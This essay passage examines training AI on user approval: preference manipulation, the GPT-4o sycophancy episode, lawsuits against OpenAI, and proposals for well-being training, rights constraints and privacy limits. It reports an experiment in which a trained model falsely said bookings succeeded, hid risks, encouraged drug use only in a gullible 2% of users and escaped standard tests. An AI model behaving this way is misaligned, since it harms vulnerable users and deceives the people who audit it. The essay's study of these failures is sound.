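| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
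| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one; it also pushes Derek into poetry and holds him there |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people to outgrow their views, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | The system often can't do anything, and teaching is forbidden |
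| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The system serves clickbait |
| An idealised version of the person's | Somebody has to decide what is ideal, and pursuing it may still change the person for the worse, as with Derek |
| Every version's, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | The system often can't do anything, because one version of Bob objects |

The standards that permit useful influence also permit some manipulation, and the strictest ones forbid even harmless influence. For example, if a standard required the consent of every possible version of a person, a music teacher could not teach a pupil who currently hates practising.

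RLHF is closest to the second row, since people usually judge a reply after reading it. A persuasive reply can change the reader's standards before the reader applies them. The sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have worked this way.

Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't remove the problem. A system that plans only a short way ahead has no time for slow persuasion, but it also doesn't take into account that clickbait is driving readers away. A system that plans further ahead does, but it can also influence people over a longer period and has more time to collect the resulting reward.

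These simple examples show that each standard can fail, though not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every version of the person's preferences and exactly how its actions would change them. Better data about Bob therefore wouldn't prevent these failures or tell a developer which version of his preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having settled this question.

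### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training would lead a language model to act on the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by language models.

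In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made users happier for the rest of the conversation if they tried it, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users talked to the model as a therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage those urges. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

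Not every user would realistically reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated that test with only 2% of users doing so. The background notes on these users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the notes gave a different cue and didn't mention gullibility.

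Harm on this scale is easy to miss. An auditor who reads 50 of these conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect it, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harmful therapy but improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

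Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful when trained this way. But the users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are or how often they would reward a chatbot for harming them. The model also needed information about the user it was talking to. It usually has no such information about paid annotators, which makes them harder to target, but a chatbot that keeps a record of its users has a great deal.

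Evidence from real people covers only parts of this. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time in which RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, but OpenAI did not report whether it treated vulnerable users differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It examines whether models manipulate people, not whether training on users' ratings teaches them to. A direct test would be hard to run ethically because it would mean letting a model learn to exploit people.

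### Telling manipulation from education

Teachers and therapists change people on purpose, and an assistant that never changed anyone would be useless for either job. Bob's scores would be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, although most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case is sometimes not enough to determine the right standard.

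It helps more to look at how the change came about than to ask whether people are glad afterwards, because Bob is glad in both cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from its effect on what people believe and do. A model can try to manipulate somebody and fail, or change their mind with a sound argument.

Suppose two apps both persuade the smoker to give up, and she is grateful to both. One showed her accurate figures on disease and answered her questions. The other invented a frightening test result. Only the first would still have worked if she had known everything it was doing. This is a useful test, and it also catches the false bookings and missing drawbacks in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. It works less well for a chatbot that selects true facts to suit its purpose. In that case, it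 helps to ask whether the chatbot would have mentioned the same facts if they had lowered its reward.

Neither test is perfect. A therapist may not explain every technique in advance, and small children don't understand why they are learning to read. Some people also knowingly accept influence that bypasses argument, such as an app that nags them to exercise. Prior consent can justify much of this influence, but people also change their minds about what they consented to. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. The assistant must then either break the commitment she asked for or override her present wishes.

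Feedback can also discourage a system from educating people. Suppose an assistant tells the resigned man that his landlord has to fix the damp and that his illness is treatable. He may become angry and dissatisfied, perhaps for months, and rate the assistant poorly. An assistant that instead tells him he is coping admirably and that plenty of people have it worse will get better ratings, though he will stay in the damp room.

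## What is owed to people when the signal cannot represent them?

By the measure its developer chose, an assistant that keeps the resigned man content in his damp room is a success. The argument that the developer owes him something better has four premises:

1. A developer acts on people through a signal, because the signal shapes how the system treats them.
2. The signal omits or distorts part of their welfare.
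3. The developer can foresee this.
4. Anyone who acts on other people through a measure they can see is faulty is answerable for how they read it.

If all four are true, the developer is answerable for how it interprets the signal, but it isn't to blame for every harm. A doctor who relies on a blood test should know what the test misses, explain her decisions and change the treatment if it fails, but she doesn't have to guarantee a cure.

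### Testing the premises

A chatbot's developer is responsible for its replies because the developer decides how it responds to all its users. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, the model's replies changed even when users asked the same things as before. Other companies can share this responsibility. A company that builds a counselling app on somebody else's model knows that its users are distressed, which the model's developer may not know. The app company is better placed to notice when a user who gives a good rating is in trouble, though it may be unable to change the training.

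Experiments on sycophantic and warm chatbots support the claim that signals omit part of people's welfare. Every measure omits something, so an omission alone doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. The maker of a bathroom scale, for example, wrongs nobody by not measuring cholesterol. An omission matters more when a developer optimises the signal strongly and when the missing part of welfare is important. A developer who trains a companion app for lonely people on session length therefore has much more to check than one who trains a coding assistant on whether programs run.

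Foresight is harder to establish in particular cases. A developer can foresee a kind of harm without knowing who will suffer it. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April 2025 update, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. It also wrote that a year earlier, people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice. That partly excuses OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy, but not for launching the update after its own testers had raised doubts. Developers have less excuse now, because researchers have since published experiments on the problem.

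Plaintiffs have made foresight central to their cases. *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Brooks, 2025) alleges that ChatGPT caused a mental health crisis in a user with no history of mental illness, and calls the harm a "foreseeable consequence" of OpenAI's decision to cut safety testing short. Florida sued in June 2026, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

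OpenAI accepted something close to the fourth premise when it wrote, in explaining one launch, that interpreting feedback correctly was its responsibility. The statement doesn't settle legal liability, but it makes it hard for the company to argue that a model was acceptable because users liked it. OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when tests with users look good. The promise is useful only if someone at the company has the authority to overrule good ratings.

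### The user's choice

Some adults may want a flattering companion, and a company that provides one can defend it as respecting their choice when they know what they are getting. Users can't see which signals shaped a chatbot, though. Many of them approved of what it did, but a thumbs-up for advice about a quarrel isn't an informed judgement that the advice helped.

Approval is also a poor defence when the system helped to produce it. If a chatbot has convinced somebody that the neighbours are spies, that person's gratitude results from the false belief. The neighbours had no say in the matter, and children can't consent as adults can.

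Even an adult's choice excuses only some of the ways others treat them. A bar may serve a customer who wants to drink, but it may not tell them the drinks contain no alcohol.

### The states' lawsuits

The attorneys general of eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026, accusing it of misleading people about safety in this way. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits are coordinated and mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them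 dependent.

Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). In June, 42 states had already demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

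*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". In the same statement, the company offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

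OpenAI is right that no system can be perfect, but being answerable doesn't require perfection. Its figures on teenagers are less reassuring, because the average would still be under 15 minutes a day if 2% of them spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also use it for advice about despair.

The states still have to prove their allegations. Showing that a chatbot encouraged a delusion is easier than showing that the person would otherwise have been well, or that training on approval was the cause. The suits also rely largely on consumer protection law, which mainly addresses whether a company misled people. A company could describe its chatbot honestly and still train it on a signal that leaves out much of its users' welfare.

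### Autonomy and welfare

A developer who is honest about the product must still decide how a chatbot should treat the smoker. Suppose she asks where to buy cheaper cigarettes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could serve, including a person's intentions and interests. The smoker intends to buy cigarettes, but quitting would benefit her health. Respect for her autonomy, meaning her authority over her own life, favours answering the question, while concern for her welfare favours trying to change her mind.

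Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill opposed it for adults but made an exception for ignorance. You may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, the decision is his. By this standard, the chatbot may mention the risks of smoking and offer help with quitting, but should then answer her question. It shouldn't lie about the shops or secretly steer her.

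Giving people information often serves both their autonomy and their welfare, so the two conflict less often than it may seem. They still conflict when a smoker wants to quit each morning but wants a cigarette each evening, because it isn't clear which wish she would want a chatbot to respect.

A developer can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, either, because a chatbot trained on approval already influences people by affirming some choices and keeping quiet about others. Even if nobody intended that influence, that doesn't make it more respectful than advice the user asked for.

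### A mode trained for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in. Approval would remain a reasonable target for tasks like coding and summarising, where people can judge the result at once. The new mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, and it would answer three questions differently:

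| Question | Training on approval | Well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| When does the developer measure success? | At the end of a reply | Days or weeks later, by outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals |
| Who counts? | The user | The user, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups the system affirms or challenges |
| How does the assistant help? | It complies unless a safety rule intervenes | The user chooses its role; it may disagree, but must explain why, and the user can overrule it |

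Users could choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. If a man says he wants to leave his job, the concierge might draft the resignation letter, the collaborator might go through his reasons, and the coach might ask how he will pay the rent.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether an ambiguous romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer that may well be true. Repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, but a judge who sees one reply at a time has no reason to score it lower.

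They suggest several ways to reward such conversations as a whole. Scoring each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, would take the fewest resources, but researchers would first have to check that these habits lead to better outcomes. Comparing complete conversations by how things turned out would take the most. Developers could also train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation.

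Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 0.3 before the assistant's first reply, 0.5 after it and 0.4 after the second and last reply, and a follow-up then measures the actual outcome as 0.7. Rewarding each change gives 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, which total 0.4. The total is always the actual outcome minus the starting prediction, so a reply that only makes things look better for a while adds nothing to it. The assistant gets feedback at every step, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

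Any such outcome is also a proxy. A chatbot could reduce regret by convincing people that their bad decisions were good ones. Anderson and colleagues therefore want separate targets for truthfulness and for users' control over their lives, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. This should help, but developers would have to detect manipulation reliably enough to limit it.

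### Would a company define the good life?

A company that trains for well-being must choose how to measure it. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one philosophical theory, but the choice of questionnaire can favour one. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one option they mention, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, so the resigned man might score well. He would score much lower on a measure that included housing and health. If one company's chatbot advised a large part of the population, the company's choice of measure could push many people towards the same idea of a good life. The company might also hesitate to adopt a measure on which people would score higher if they used its product less.

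Arguably, people also have to discover their values for themselves. A woman choosing between law and music may not know what matters to her until she has tried one of them. A man training for a marathon may find that he would rather paint. A coach rewarded for the man's progress towards his stated goal would treat this discovery as a failure.

Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement, and could change their goals or leave. Companies would publish what each mode is trained for, so that outsiders could compare that claim with the mode's behaviour. Anderson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer people too.

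These protections address the objection fairly well for an adult who wants a coach. But the resigned man has no reason to look for one, and neither does somebody who is sure the neighbours are spies. An opt-in mode also leaves the default unchanged for everyone else. A developer could do more for these people by testing the default mode for serious harm, without training it towards a full theory of the good life. Gabriel notes that people disagree less about the core of well-being, such as health, security and relationships, than about what is ultimately rational. A company can notice that its chatbot is encouraging delusions without knowing whether a user should prefer law to music.

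### Claims that should not be weighed

Some moral claims may not belong in a reward. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism, since in both, the best action is the one that produces the most good. But rights are claims that an individual holds against a group, and they are hard to add up.

Suppose a chatbot can entertain fans by revealing an actor's medical history. Each fan gains 1, and the actor loses 1,000. A system that maximises the total will keep the history private if there are 900 fans but reveal it if there are 1,100. Raising the actor's loss to 10,000 only raises the number of fans needed. If the actor has a right to privacy, the system should rule out disclosure before it adds up gains and losses.

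A constraint like this also protects people who give no feedback, such as a user's sister or a partner the user is quarrelling with. The developer can apply it without knowing how much this actor would suffer or collecting ratings from everyone a chatbot might mention.

Constraints are difficult to build, however. Gabriel notes that current methods require designers to specify them fully in advance, and that learning systems tend to satisfy them only approximately. Developers can add a separate check that blocks forbidden replies, but the check has to recognise them. A rule against revealing medical records is much easier to describe than one against treating somebody with contempt.

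### The norms of a role

Rights limit what an assistant may do, but they don't define good help. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The paper would keep ordinary rewards for narrow tasks such as shopping or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they would trade cost against comfort.

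On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending one option is best, and it respects the values behind a request while leaving people free to change them. It also considers others, so if an angry user wants to hurt somebody, it would refuse to take part and might try to calm the user.

Annotators in RLHF already often judge whether a reply is truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these judgements are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences. Treating them this way changes whom a developer should ask. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that the model should be able to, and copyright holders could have a veto. People targeted by an insult may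 also be better judges of its harm than a random group of annotators.

A good assistant would surely tell the resigned man that his landlord has to fix the damp, even if the man was content before and annoyed afterwards. What he does with the information is up to him.

Feedback would still be hard to interpret under this proposal, because developers would learn the norms from people's judgements, and people who are rushed or flattered can misjudge honesty as easily as anything else. An assistant's role is also unsettled, since it could resemble a concierge's or a coach's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some existing norms are oppressive, so they want the people affected to negotiate the standards, so that each system follows rules that nobody could reasonably reject.

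### Fair principles under disagreement

People who disagree about morality will also disagree about such standards. Gabriel thinks the aim should be to find principles that people can accept as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found that theory, others could reasonably doubt it, and a powerful system that followed it would impose it on them. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

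One approach is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give little guidance on what to aim for. Published codes of AI ethics also seem to agree. A review of 84 codes found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in them. Fairness can also mean different things in different codes.

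Another approach is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks these people would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The veil helps with cases like the simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use in 2% of its users. Anyone who might be one of the 2% would hardly accept that risk in return for slightly more pleasant conversations for everyone else.

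The remaining approach is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure, which brings back the problems Arrow identified. The veil of ignorance avoids these problems, but its weakness is that a developer can apply it without consulting anyone. Its conclusions are more convincing if the people affected have a chance to reject them.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions or rules by their results, can reply that honoring a claim can still do harm even if we refuse to weigh it. For example, somebody might die because a chatbot kept a user's secret. Constraints can also conflict, and then somebody has to decide which matters more.

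Because signals are unreliable, following a firm rule can have better results than judging each case. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to break a user's confidence in 1,000 cases. Breaking it is justified in 50 of them, and the assistant judges each case correctly 90% of the time. It will break confidence in 45 of the justified cases and 95 of the others. Never breaking confidence would have better results, unless each justified disclosure does more than about twice as much good as each mistaken one does harm. Saving a life easily does that much good, which supports a rule with an exception for serious danger, much like the rule many therapists follow.

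Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one could defend negotiated norms by their consequences, but they prefer to base these norms on agreement because people are unlikely ever to share one scale for ranking all outcomes. The choice matters in Gabriel's example of a scapegoat, where punishing an innocent person might prevent a riot and serve society's interests but would still be wrong.

Consequentialists and people who believe in a right to privacy can agree on most constraints for today's systems, but their views would diverge if measurement improved. A consequentialist who defends privacy because signals are unreliable would have less reason to defend it once they were accurate, while someone who believes in a right to privacy would still object to the disclosure.

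### The cost of better information

Ratings contain little information about welfare, so a developer who wants to know more has to observe people more closely. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a well-being mode look for lost sleep, growing distress and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The mode would have to follow a user's conversations over time to detect these signs. Those conversations also describe partners, children and coworkers, who haven't agreed to this monitoring.

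The state lawsuits, as Bernard and Hendrix describe them, accuse OpenAI of failing to protect children and of collecting their data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Protecting children can conflict with limiting data collection, because checking ages usually requires collecting more data, at least briefly.

Consent is the usual answer, and Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little as possible. But consent means less if people must give it to use the service or can't tell what a company will infer. For example, someone who agrees to be asked next month about their mood hasn't agreed to have every message searched for signs of depression.

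Developers can learn a good deal without monitoring every user. If a trial needs 6,300 people per version to detect a small effect on well-being, and 5% of those invited agree and reply, developers would have to invite 126,000 people per version, or 252,000 to compare two. A large company could easily do this. People who refuse might be more isolated or less trusting than those who volunteer, so the results may not hold for everyone. But testing a system on a sample intrudes on far fewer people than rewarding it for each user's mood.

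EU law restricts some of the most intrusive signals. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that such systems were reliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also worried that people would find it hard to refuse these systems because of the power employers and schools have over them.

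The Act counts satisfaction as an emotion but not pain or fatigue. A school therefore can't use a language tutor that is rewarded when pupils' faces show satisfaction, but the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a tired driver. Elsewhere, companies may generally use emotion recognition if they tell people about it. From December 2027, the stricter duties for high-risk systems will also apply to it.

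Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover emotions inferred from the content of written text, because text isn't biometric data. A chatbot can therefore infer from messages that somebody is lonely without breaching the ban, though messages may reveal more than a camera would. Data protection law still applies, with stricter rules for health information.

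Closer observation doesn't always give better information. A camera in the resigned man's room would probably record a fairly contented face. An assistant could learn more by asking him whether the walls are damp and whether he has seen a doctor, and he could decline to answer.
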